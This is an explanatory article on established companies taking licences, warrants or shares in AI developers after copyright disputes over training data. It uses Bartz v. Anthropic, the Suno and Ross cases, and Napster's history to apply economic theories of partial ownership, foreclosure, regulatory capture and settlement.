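# Incumbents' ownership stakes in AI firms: effects on incentives, competition and oversight

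## How a lawsuit can end in part-ownership of an AI company

Incumbents' ownership stakes in AI firms are shares, or rights to buy shares, that established companies hold in AI developers. An incumbent is an established company whose business a newcomer threatens or depends on. In generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, video or music on request), the incumbents are mostly record labels, film studios, news publishers and large technology firms. Several sued or threatened to sue an AI developer and later became its licensor, partner or shareholder. Many of these deals are only licences, and for others neither side has said whether shares changed hands, though news reports often call any such deal a "stake".

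### The dispute over training

To train a generative model, a developer copies a very large number of books, recordings, pictures or web pages onto its own machines and adjusts the model until it predicts the material well. The copying leads to lawsuits because copyright law reserves it to the rights holder, the person or company that owns a work and can license it or sue over its use. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes dozens of US lawsuits whose central issue is whether training on unlicensed works infringes copyright or counts as fair use.

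Fair use is the US defence that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. There is no formula for combining them. According to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025), AI companies argue that their systems study existing works to learn to create new ones. Purpose and market effect played a large role in the first three rulings on AI training, according to a guide by the Ohio State University Libraries.

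Those rulings differ. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. A trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, and an appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the appeals court's decision as the first US appellate ruling on the question. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

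Two federal judges in California had instead leaned towards the AI developers in June 2025. One held that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, could train on books it had bought and scanned. The other ruled for Meta, though the law professor Contreras (2026) reads that decision to mean that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly. Early in 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly "transformative" (it puts the works to a new purpose, which favours the developer), but found that courts disagreed sharply on other points.

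The Ross appeal has not settled the argument over generative AI, because Ross's tool did not generate anything. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) thinks the court's reasoning extends to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. It is still unclear how far a chatbot or a song generator competes with the works it was trained on, and a lot of money depends on the answer.

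### Why both sides bargain

Uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle, but it can also prevent a deal if they disagree about the odds. Suppose a rights holder and a developer agree that the rights holder has a chance *p* of winning an award *D*. The rights holder expects *pD* from a trial, minus its legal costs. The developer expects to lose *pD*, plus its own costs. Any payment between those two sums suits both better than a trial. But if the rights holder puts its chance of winning much higher than the developer does, there may be no such payment. This happens when the gap between their estimates of *p*, multiplied by *D*, exceeds their combined costs. *D* can be very large because US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so even a small disagreement about the odds can amount to a large sum. On this arithmetic alone, large copyright cases should be more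 likely to go to trial.

Fear of losing, however, pushes both sides toward settling early. A young company cannot survive the worst case, so it will pay well over *pD* to avoid it. A rights holder that loses on fair use also loses leverage over every other developer.

Some investors plan for the cost of lawsuits from the start. The three largest music companies (Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group) sued the song generator Suno in June 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic’s $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025) reports that their amended complaint quotes an early Suno investor saying he probably would not have invested if the company had held label deals when it started. The labels take this as proof that he meant to cover the cost of the lawsuits.

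### Cash for past copying: the Anthropic authors' settlement

In the loosest form of settlement, the rights holder takes money, signs a release of claims (a promise not to sue over past conduct), and has no further ties to the company. The largest example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors filed in August 2024. During the exchange of documents before trial, Anthropic revealed that it had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on purchased books was fair use, but he did not excuse the piracy. In July he let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to a qualifying pirated book, with a trial due that December. Anthropic agreed to settlement terms on 25 August. Because the class action covered only piracy, Alsup's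 fair use ruling on training applies only to the three named authors, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out.

The final list contained 482,460 books. A defeat would have cost Anthropic between about $362 million, at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 a book, and about $72 billion, at the maximum. Fortune (2025) wrote that the company had sidestepped an existential risk. The authors also faced risks, since Alsup thought their success at trial was "not assured", according to Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026).

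Under the settlement described in that motion, Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest, about $3,000 a book, and destroys the pirated files and any copies made from them. Anthropic also states that no part of the two libraries was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Class members give up claims over the listed books that arose before 25 August 2025, but keep every claim about what the models produce. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from one of the authors' law firms, adds that Anthropic gets no licence for future training. The authors and publishers get no royalties or shares.

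Opinions of the settlement's size depend on what it is compared with. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) quotes the authors' lawyers, who pointed out that $3,000 is four times the statutory minimum. It is also 2% of the maximum. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune that the settlement was "modest" because it dealt with the one thing Alsup found egregious and was too small to threaten Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic has conceded nothing on training. Its deputy general counsel said in a statement, carried in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Historic $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Gets Judge’s OK*, that the ruling in favour of training on books "remains the law today".

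Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.5 million, which left roughly $3,127 for each claimed book. By default, the author and publisher split that sum equally if the publishing contract is still in force. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and can therefore expect around $21 million.

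Law firms outside the class counsel team filed two appeals over fees, and a class member filed a late appeal against the settlement itself. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), both sides nonetheless agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, unless a court lets a late appeal proceed. The official Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site said the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due in the week of 23 November, with the rest to follow Anthropic's last instalment.

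Those instalments meant that the authors still depended on Anthropic's finances after settling. Anthropic agreed to pay $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, and two sums of $450 million by September 2026 and September 2027, or earlier if it raised enough new money. Had it collapsed after the first payment, the authors would have been waiting for $1.2 billion alongside its other creditors. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that the company's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the final payment forward to within 30 days. Once that money arrives, Anthropic's finances will no longer affect what the class receives.

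### Closer ties: licences, shares and joint products

A licence is permission to use copyrighted works on stated terms, usually for payment. Many settlements could sensibly combine a licence for future use with a release of claims over past use. The rights holder gives up its right to object to the licensed uses while the licence runs. If the AI firm fails, the rights holder loses future fees but keeps its catalogue and can license it to others.

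The licence a developer buys may cover a model's outputs rather than its training. The law professor Matthew Sag told Eva Roytburg, for *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (2025), that AI companies pay for permission to produce outputs that would otherwise infringe, such as a video of Darth Vader, because their legal case for unlicensed training is "very strong". He said this nine months before the developer lost the Ross appeal.

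Under a licence with revenue sharing, the rights holder's payment rises and falls with the AI product's sales. The rights holder accepts less certain income in return for a share of the growth, and that income stops if the product fails. A successful song generator may also owe some of its sales to drawing listeners away from the label's own recordings, and those listeners will not necessarily return if the generator shuts down.

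Shares tie the rights holder to the whole company, not just to one product. They also give a developer with a high valuation but little cash something to offer instead of money. When the major labels amended their complaint in September 2025, Suno had raised $125 million and was valued at about $500 million, according to Music Business Worldwide. Maximum damages on some 3,300 recordings would have come to about as much as the company was worth, and the complaint suggested that Suno had copied millions. Settling the suit should make the shares more valuable, so a claimant that accepts them gets part of the value it creates by dropping its claim. But it gives up cash, and if the firm later goes bankrupt, the shares will probably be worthless and the claimant will, in effect, have released its claims for nothing.

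Warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a set price, carry less risk. A warrant for a million shares at $10 each is worth $20 million if the shares reach $30. If they fall to $5, the holder doesn't have to buy. In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced an agreement that combined a three-year licence for more than 200 characters with warrants and a planned $1 billion investment. Sag saw the investment as a substitute for revenue sharing, since OpenAI had not yet worked out its revenue model and there was little to share.

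In the closest arrangement, the two companies build a product together and the rights holder controls part of the design. A label might decide which recordings a song generator can draw on, whether users can download the results, and whose voices it may imitate. In return, the label commits staff and plans to one developer and takes on some responsibility for how the product behaves. If the partnership fails, the label loses the product, the work it put in and the time it could have spent with another partner, in addition to any loss on shares. Such a partnership does not have to include shares. An incumbent can also acquire shares without a lawsuit by investing, as the major labels have in Stability AI, a maker of image and audio generators.

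### What a stake brings its owner

A stake can give its holder a share of the company's profit, through dividends or a rising share price. It can also bring inside information, such as accounts, product plans and legal assessments, and influence through votes, a board seat, or a veto over particular decisions such as a sale of the company.

Investors often get some of profit, influence and information without the others. A holder of non-voting shares gets profit without influence, while a board observer can read the board's papers but cannot vote. A warrant normally offers only a possible gain until its holder uses it to buy shares. Contracts can also supply what shares do not. A licence with approval rights gives influence over a product, and a right to audit royalties gives access to at least some of the company's accounts.

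A passive stake gives its owner no influence over a company's decisions. A controlling stake lets its owner make those decisions, usually because it carries more than half the votes, although a smaller stake can be enough when the other shares are spread among many shareholders. Many stakes fall between the two, and an announcement that gives only the sum invested does not show how much influence the investor has.

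### Competition, regulation and accountability

The first concern about these deals is that they could reduce competition. A label that owns part of one AI music company has a reason to refuse licences to that company's rivals, or to charge them more. But the deals could also increase competition, because a label may be the only kind of partner that can help launch a lawful rival to the big technology firms.

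Another worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement are bent towards a private interest and away from the public one. Rights holders and AI developers have mostly asked governments for opposite things. If they become partners, they might start asking for the same things, including rules that a large company with licences can comply with but a newcomer cannot.

Part-ownership can also weaken the pressure for AI accountability, which means making AI developers disclose what they do, answer for harm and put it right, because an owner has less to gain from a lawsuit that damages its own investment. The Anthropic case is a small, poorly documented example. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also publishes books, some of which Anthropic had pirated. In the comments under Writer Beware's report, an author with Amazon's publishing arm said they understood that Amazon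 had assigned its settlement rights to its authors because of the conflict of interest. Amazon's own explanation may differ, but a company in that position has a financial interest in both the payer and the recipient of the settlement.

Copyright accountability concerns what a developer copied, whether it pays, and whether it deletes what it had no right to keep. It is separate from safety accountability, which concerns how a developer tests its systems, what it reports when they go wrong, and who answers for the injuries they cause. *Bartz* produced a good deal of copyright accountability, but the settlement's main terms do not address how Claude behaves. The case produced more than 80,000 documents, sworn testimony from several of Anthropic's founders, a $1.5 billion payment and an order to destroy the pirated files.

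A record label's copyrights let it sue over the use of its recordings, but not over a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. A deal that stops a label from suing therefore weakens copyright accountability directly. Such deals could affect safety only indirectly, for example by changing a label's lobbying or a news publisher's reporting on an AI company it partly owns, or by keeping internal documents from coming out at a trial.

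## What economic theory predicts about part-owners

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out a framework for judging how owning part of a firm affects competition. It analyses a part-owner's share of the firm's profit (financial interest) separately from their influence over its decisions (corporate control).

Suppose a technology company sells its own chatbot and owns a non-voting 20% stake in a rival chatbot maker. If the company raises its price, some customers switch to the rival, and the company receives a fifth of the profit on those customers. The stake therefore gives the company a mild reason to charge more, but gives the rival no reason to change its behavior. If the same 20% stake came with full control of the rival, each dollar of profit the rival gave up would cost the company only 20 cents. The company would then hold back the rival's products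 whenever this earned its own chatbot more than 20 cents for each dollar the rival lost. If it owned the whole rival, its chatbot would have to earn more than a dollar. A small stake with control can therefore damage competition more than a full merger, unless the other shareholders can stop the company from holding the rival back.

Nobody knows exactly how many shares bring control. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, a paper on investors who hold shares in several competing firms, O'Brien (2019) describes knowledge on this point as "unsettled". One difficulty is that many shareholders don't vote, so a stake of less than half can win a majority of the votes cast. In *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, Levy, Spiegel and Gilo (2018) use turnout figures from 2015 to estimate that this takes a 41.5% stake on average, and a 29.1% stake in companies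 worth less than $300 million. A private start-up usually has a few large investors who do vote, so a minority holder there depends more on the vetoes and board seats it can negotiate.

### Refusing to license a rival

Record labels deal with AI firms mainly as suppliers, so the worry about labels owning shares in those firms is foreclosure. Foreclosure means denying a rival an input or customers it needs, or offering them only on worse terms.

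Take an invented example. A label owns a share *a* of AI firm A, which runs a song generator. A rival, B, offers the label $30 million for a licence. If the label refuses, B cannot compete, A's profit rises by $200 million, and the label saves $25 million in sales of its own recordings that B would have taken. The label does better by refusing when

200*a* + 25 > 30,

which means when it owns more than 2.5% of A. With no shares, it would license B and come out $5 million ahead. With 5%, it comes out $5 million ahead by refusing. It doesn't need a vote or a board seat at A, because the decision to license is its own.

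Levy and colleagues derive the general rule that a supplier with a stake in one buyer cuts off the other if the stake is at least *L*/*G*, where *L* is what the supplier loses by refusing and *G* is what the favoured buyer gains. Here *L* is $30 million − $25 million = $5 million and *G* is $200 million, so the threshold is 2.5%. The $25 million is an addition to their model, in which the supplier sells nothing to the public itself. Without it, the threshold would be 15%. With it, the threshold would rise to 10% if A gained only $50 million from B's absence, or to 17.5% if B instead offered $60 million. A small stake can therefore change the decision when the label was already close to indifferent and A has a lot to gain.

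B can also raise its offer. A label with no shares in A would accept anything above $25 million, but one with a 5% stake would want more than $35 million. If the licence is worth that much to B, it will pay, and the stake will raise the price of the licence rather than lead the label to refuse.

A good objection is that A could simply buy an exclusive licence instead of giving the label shares, since excluding B is worth $200 million to A and the label needs only a little over $5 million to agree. Arguments of this general kind made Chicago School economists sceptical that joint ownership of suppliers and customers harms competition, though Riordan (2005), in a survey of the field, notes that later theories of harm featured prominently in some merger reviews. In this invented example, a stake adds most where the parties would rather not write down an exclusive contract, perhaps because a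 competition authority might read it. A can hand over shares without asking for anything in return, and the label will work out for itself that B has become a less attractive customer.

The prediction also depends on some assumptions about the market:

- B must need the licence. If courts decide that training on unlicensed recordings is fair use, B can train without the label's permission and a refusal achieves much less.
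- The catalogues must add to one another. In the model, a buyer earns more when it has more inputs and its rival has fewer. If listeners hardly noticed that one label's music was missing from B, A would gain little.
- A must keep the gain. Levy and colleagues point out that once a rival is weaker, the other suppliers can charge the favoured buyer more. The other labels would take part of A's $200 million.
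- The refusal must be public and final. Otherwise the label could quietly offer B its catalogue for slightly less than another label was charging. B would drop the other label, A would face a rival no stronger than before, and the first label would collect a fee after all.

### How the owner came by its shares

A label might not want to buy shares in A just to shut out B if many small investors own A, because each of them will hold out for the price the shares will reach once B is gone. The label would then make nothing on the shares and still lose its $5 million, so Levy and colleagues conclude that the purchase won't lead to foreclosure. If A has one controlling shareholder, the two can agree on a price, and the label can profitably shut out B when that shareholder's part of the gain is larger than the label's loss. Levy and colleagues find that foreclosure is harder when a supplier owns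 part of a buyer than when the two fully merge.

Shares issued to settle a lawsuit don't fit this analysis very well. The AI firm issues new shares in return for a release of claims, so the label doesn't have to win over reluctant shareholders. Levy and colleagues do not model this route, but it seems to remove the main obstacle they identify.

Their results are more worrying when the buyer takes a stake in the supplier. For example, a technology firm might gain control of a news publisher with 35% of its shares. Refusing to license other AI developers would cost the publisher $50 million and bring the technology firm $20 million. A full owner would not refuse, because it would bear the whole loss. The 35% owner would gain from refusing, because it would bear only $17.5 million of the loss and the publisher's other shareholders would bear the remaining $32.5 million. Levy and colleagues think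 competition authorities should worry more about such purchases than about full mergers, especially if the supplier's shares were widely held beforehand. They also cite studies that found cable companies favoured the television networks they owned.

According to *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership*, a part-owner's incentive to foreclose can be higher than in a full merger, the same, or lower. This depends on how well company law protects minority shareholders and how freely the part-owner can move profit out of the company through the prices the two firms charge each other.

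### Raising a rival's costs

Making B's licence more expensive is one way to raise a rival's costs. An older theory held that companies drive out competitors through predatory pricing, selling at a loss until they give up, but this means large losses now for an uncertain gain later. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that raising a competitor's costs is often cheaper and quicker. The competitor produces less even if it stays in business, and the dominant company can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. Their examples include suppliers who refuse to deal with a rival, an industry-wide wage agreement that hits firms with many workers hardest, and a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

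In their model, one dominant firm faces many small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. Suppose a measure adds an amount *m* to the small firms' cost of serving one more customer. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

*m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*)*f*)),

where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* is the percentage fall in total demand when the price rises by 1%, and *f* is the percentage increase in the small firms' supply for the same price rise.

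Suppose a new licensing rule costs small song generators $4 a subscriber, the dominant firm has half the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2. The price rises by $2. The dominant firm benefits if the rule costs it less than $2 a subscriber, and the rule may cost it nothing if it already has all the licences. But if customers can easily do without song generators, so that *e* is 4, the price rises by only 80 cents, and a dominant firm with licences would gain only a little.

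Customers usually lose, since they pay more for the same product. Salop and Scheffman allow for an exception when the measure makes people want the product more. Some listeners might well prefer a song generator whose musicians had agreed to take part, so they would get something in return for the higher price.

### Suing a company one partly owns

Now suppose the label thinks A itself copied its recordings. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *D* the damages and *c* its legal costs. Winning brings in *D* but takes *aD* off the value of the label's shares, so its expected gain from suing is

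(1 − *a*)*pD* − *c*.

Suppose the label's chance of winning (*p*) is 0.5, damages (*D*) are $100 million and the cost of suing (*c*) is $10 million. A label without shares in A then expects to gain $40 million from suing, and a label with 5% of A expects to gain $37.5 million. The lawsuit stays worthwhile until the label owns 80% of A. A 5% stake can deter only suits that were barely worth filing, because it raises the chance of winning at which the label breaks even from 10% to about 10.5%.

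A release of claims eliminates the label's whole $40 million expected gain from suing, so when a settlement includes both shares and a release, the release matters far more than the shares for past copying. For future copying, the label's licence income probably matters more than its shares. If suing A would end a partnership worth $50 million to the label, the label would lose $10 million on average by suing, even if it owned no shares.

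The formula may understate the effect of the shares, because a verdict can reduce a company's value by more than the damages. If A is worth $500 million and losing the case would destroy it, a 5% holder that wins would lose $25 million on its shares. If the holder can still collect its damages, its expected gain from suing is then $27.5 million, so it should still sue. The formula may also overstate the effect, because it assumes that the people who decide on lawsuits care about the shares. In a large music company, the legal department may never consider a small investment.

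The same shares give the label more reason to sue B. If a win would drive B out of the market and raise A's profit by $200 million, a 5% stake in A adds $10 million to the label's gain from winning, or $5 million to its expected gain from suing if it has a 50% chance of winning. Someone who only counted the label's lawsuits might therefore miss the stake's effect on whom it sues.

### Why a label may prefer shares to royalties

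Record labels owe their artists part of the royalties they collect. Whether labels also owe artists part of a shareholding depends on their contracts. Artists raised this question about the major labels' shares in Spotify.

Suppose artists get 25% of royalties and nothing from shares. The label keeps $75 of every $100 in royalties, so $75 of shares would be worth just as much to it. Both companies therefore prefer any amount of shares between $75 and $100 to the royalties. If A gives the label $85 of shares instead of $100 in royalties, the label is $10 better off, A saves $15, and the artists lose $25. The companies can cause this loss without intending to, just by looking for the deal that is best for the two of them.

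Shares in a start-up are risky and hard to sell, so the label may value them at less than their expected worth. If it discounts them by 20%, it will want about $94 of shares to replace $100 of royalties, and A still saves money. At a discount of 25%, the advantage of paying in shares disappears. It also disappears if the label has promised to share gains from the shares with its artists, or thinks that its best-known artists would leave if it didn't.

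### When former opponents want the same rules

The invented numbers so far are based on the law staying the same, but companies can also try to change it. The best-known economic account of how they do so is by George Stigler of the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have associated it with the idea ever since.

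Stigler argued that industries often ask governments for rules instead of money because new firms would claim a share of the money. American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy for this reason, although the quotas cost consumers about twice as much as the refiners would have needed in cash. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new firms. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

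Industries also seek rules about other industries' products. Stigler's example is butter producers, who want to suppress margarine and encourage bread. This part of his theory fits AI deals best. To a record label with no financial stake in AI music, every song generator is a competing product, like margarine. Once the label owns shares in a generator or collects royalties from it, that generator becomes more like bread, while unlicensed ones remain competitors. The label and its partner should then both favour a rule that requires a licence for training. An AI firm that still trains on unlicensed music should continue to oppose it.

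Stigler argued that an industry's success in getting a rule also depended on the "defensive power" of those it would hurt. In the early 1930s, railroads wanted low weight limits for trucks, but farmers who owned trucks did not. He found that states with more farm trucks allowed heavier trucks. By the same reasoning, rights holders and AI developers restrain each other only as long as they disagree.

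Some of Stigler's own observations point the other way. He thought small firms had more political influence than their size would suggest. The smallest oil refiners, for example, got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. He also noted that some trades, such as domestic service, are very hard to close to newcomers. A ban on unlicensed song generators that people run on their own computers might also be hard to enforce. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds his core argument compelling but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. That seems right for copyright, where a licensing rule can benefit a label and its partner and still be good for musicians.

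In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules attract public support. He used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they remove the competition for a day. Regulators are content too, because the law is simple to administer. In AI music, musicians who ask for consent and payment would be the Baptists, a licensed AI firm that wants its unlicensed rivals off the market would be the bootlegger, and a label could be a bit of both.

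In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory gives a reason to look closely at the details of a rule with such mixed support. Musicians might be happy with a rule that charged each AI firm in proportion to its sales. A wealthy licensed firm would prefer a large fixed fee, which a newcomer would struggle to pay.

### What settlements do to the law

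Deals can also affect which legal questions courts answer. The law professor Marc Galanter divided the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who have many similar cases. *Do Repeat Players Behave Differently in Russia?* (1999) quotes his definition of a repeat player as having "low stakes" in any one case and the resources to pursue its long-run interests. It can therefore "play for rules", as *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* summarizes his argument. It settles cases that might set an unfavorable precedent, often quietly, and fights those it expects to win.

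Suppose an AI developer faces ten copyright suits and expects to lose the two with the best evidence. If it settles those two and fights the other eight, only the weaker cases will set precedents. The major record labels can afford good lawyers and keep detailed records of what they own, so their suits are likely to be among those worth settling. Musicians who sue alone, most of whom rarely go to court, would then have to argue against precedents set in other people's weak cases.

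But the majors are repeat players too. They know that a cheap settlement with one AI firm will lower the next one's offer, and they may refuse a good offer to seek a precedent. When both sides litigate to shape the rules, Galanter's theory doesn't predict which side will get the rules it wants. The theory also assumes that developers can tell strong cases from weak ones in advance, which is hard while judges disagree about fair use. Galanter called his claims speculative and tentative in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Twenty-five years later, Lempert wrote in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing was important to litigation.

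In *Against Settlement* (1984), Owen Fiss of Yale denied that settlement is generally preferable to judgment, and his objections went beyond who wins. *Justices seek justice, not peace* (2008), a post on a mediator's blog, lists four of them: the parties may have unequal power, the person who agrees may lack the authority to do so, the court has no basis for staying involved, and the result is peace instead of justice.

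Unequal power is not much of a problem between a major label and a well-funded AI firm. The objection about consent is stronger, because a label may sign away claims over recordings whose performers had no say. The objection about the court's involvement is also stronger, because a judge can enforce a judgment and adjust it later, whereas a private licence leaves enforcement to two companies that now make money together. The last objection is the most serious for AI, because a settlement between a label and a developer leaves everyone else without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

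The mediator who wrote the post thought Fiss was "way off the mark". A more moderate reply, in *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), is that litigation and settlement have come to depend on each other, and that the rules of civil procedure encourage settlement at almost every stage. *Bartz*, for example, settled only after a ruling on fair use and the disclosure of what Anthropic had downloaded. Issacharoff and Klonoff observe in *The Public Value of Settlement* that Fiss himself invites a distinction between important cases and everyday disputes. The lawsuits over AI training are surely important. Even so, the public needs judgments in only a few of them, brought by plaintiffs who can afford an appeal, and one more settlement does little harm if such plaintiffs are still in court.

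### The case for letting incumbents own shares

Defenders of these stakes can argue that they lower prices. When a label charges an AI firm for each subscriber, the AI firm adds its own margin, and the final price is higher than the one that would maximize the two companies' combined profit. A label that owns part of the AI firm also loses a share of that firm's profit when subscribers stay away, so it charges less.

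Suppose a song generator would have 100,000 subscribers if it were free, loses 1,000 of them for every dollar it charges per year, and has no costs apart from the label's fee. With no stake, the label does best with a fee of $50 per subscriber, and the AI firm then charges $75. If the label owns 20% of the firm, its best fee falls to about $44 and the price to about $72. If it owns 5%, the price falls by only 64 cents. If the AI firm pays a lump sum instead of a fee per subscriber, the label's stake doesn't affect the price.

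Hunold and Schluetter report that earlier research on stakes without control generally found this benefit when suppliers owned part of their customers, but not when customers owned part of their suppliers. They credit the second finding to Greenlee and Raskovich (2006). *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* presents a model in which customers' stakes in their suppliers raise prices. An AI firm that owned part of a label would collect some of the royalties its competitors paid, so it would have less reason to take customers from them.

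Part-ownership can also encourage investment. A label may have to sort through its recordings and get its artists' consent for one AI firm, and the firm may have to build filters that work only with that label's catalogue. Each might hold back for fear that the other will demand better terms once the money is spent. Greenlee and Raskovich, whom Gonçalves quotes, suggest that a partial stake can help to "align the interests of the target and acquirer" and encourage such spending. A small stake aligns them only slightly, however. If the label demands an extra $20 million after the filters are ready, a 10% stake means it bears only $2 million of that itself.

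Owners may also gain a say in what the firm does. A lawsuit is a slow way to influence an AI firm, because the label may wait years to find out what the firm copied, and damages mostly compensate for past harm. An investor can ask for training records before a model is released and object to a feature while the engineers can still change it. This is probably the best argument for partnerships as a form of accountability, but it supports contracts more than shares, since a 5% holder can't outvote the other shareholders. Shares may add trust, if the founders are more willing to show their plans to someone who profits from them. However, a label that sees A's plans while negotiating with B could misuse them. It will also use its influence for its own purposes, which include protecting its own recordings but not necessarily anyone else's.

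Finally, the investment may pay for a lawful product that would not otherwise exist. If a start-up would otherwise go bankrupt, a settlement in shares keeps a competitor in the market and moves its users from an unlicensed service to a licensed one. If the start-up could have raised the money elsewhere and bought an ordinary licence, the public gets little in return for the risk of foreclosure. A label could reduce that risk by promising to license its partner's rivals on comparable terms. Somebody would have to check that it kept this promise, because in the example above each extra percentage point of A that the label owns raises the lowest fee it would accept from B by $2 million.

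## Record labels' stakes in digital music firms before AI

Long before AI song generators existed, record labels were acquiring stakes in companies that had used their music without permission. The five major labels in 2000, since reduced to three by mergers, were Universal, Sony, Warner, EMI and BMG, the music arm of the German media group Bertelsmann. Over the next decade they sued, financed, bought or founded many of the best-known online music services, so there is some history to compare with the theory.

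### Bertelsmann's loan to Napster

Napster let people copy music files from one another's computers. It kept an index of who had which song but stored no music itself. The major record labels sued it in December 1999. In October 2000, while the case was still running, Bertelsmann, whose music arm BMG was one of those labels, agreed to lend Napster money to build a paid membership service. The loan was convertible, so Bertelsmann could exchange the debt for shares. BMG promised to drop its part of the lawsuit once the paid service launched. The service never launched, so Bertelsmann was financing a company that its own music arm was suing.

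The Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster's Saga Back in Court* reports that Bertelsmann lent Napster $85 million, starting in late 2000. *Bertelsmann Spared From Napster Handover* (Urda, 2007) reports $50 million, which was probably the first part of that lending.

The other majors kept suing. An appeals court ruled largely in their favour in February 2001, and the injunction that followed effectively shut Napster's file-sharing service. According to *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, Napster then settled for about $26 million and declared bankruptcy. Bertelsmann tried to buy what was left. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Napster*, its last offer was conditional on Bertelsmann taking on no liability for copyright infringement. A bankruptcy judge blocked the sale in September 2002 because Napster's chief executive, who had come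 from Bertelsmann, had ties to both sides. The software company Roxio bought the Napster name.

Bertelsmann had already lost its money and its product when Universal, EMI, other record companies and a group of songwriters sued it for billions of dollars in 2003. They also sued Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had put $13 million into Napster. US law can hold a company responsible for somebody else's infringement if it had the power to stop the infringement and made money from it, or if it knew about the infringement and materially helped. Investors usually want influence and profit, which are what a plaintiff has to prove under the first rule.

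In July 2004 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who had also handled the original Napster case, refused to dismiss the suits. Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that she had expressly left open how much control an investor must have to be liable. The firm warned that investment funds would make attractive defendants because they have money when the start-up does not.

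The plaintiffs argued that Bertelsmann had disguised an investment in shares as an $85 million loan, and they asked for its lawyers' correspondence to prove it. In March 2007 an appeals court ruled that they had not presented enough evidence to obtain the correspondence. Bertelsmann had by then begun settling the claims, which eventually cost it at least $300 million on top of the loan. It paid Universal $60 million in 2006, and in 2007 it paid Warner $110 million, music publishers $130 million, and EMI an undisclosed sum.

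No court decided whether a lender in Bertelsmann's position was liable. The settlements still gave the next label a reason to keep any stake small and passive, because a backer with no say over a service is harder to blame for what it does. They also show that one label's support did little to protect Napster from the others. In 2008 the New York Post reported that managers of some well-known musicians were complaining that the artists had received none of the Napster money. The labels replied that they were still working out how to share it.

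### MP3.com: a defendant that its plaintiff bought

MP3.com launched a service in January 2000 that let people listen to their own CDs over the internet. A customer put a disc into a computer to prove ownership, and MP3.com then streamed the same album from its servers. The company had bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them without asking the labels.

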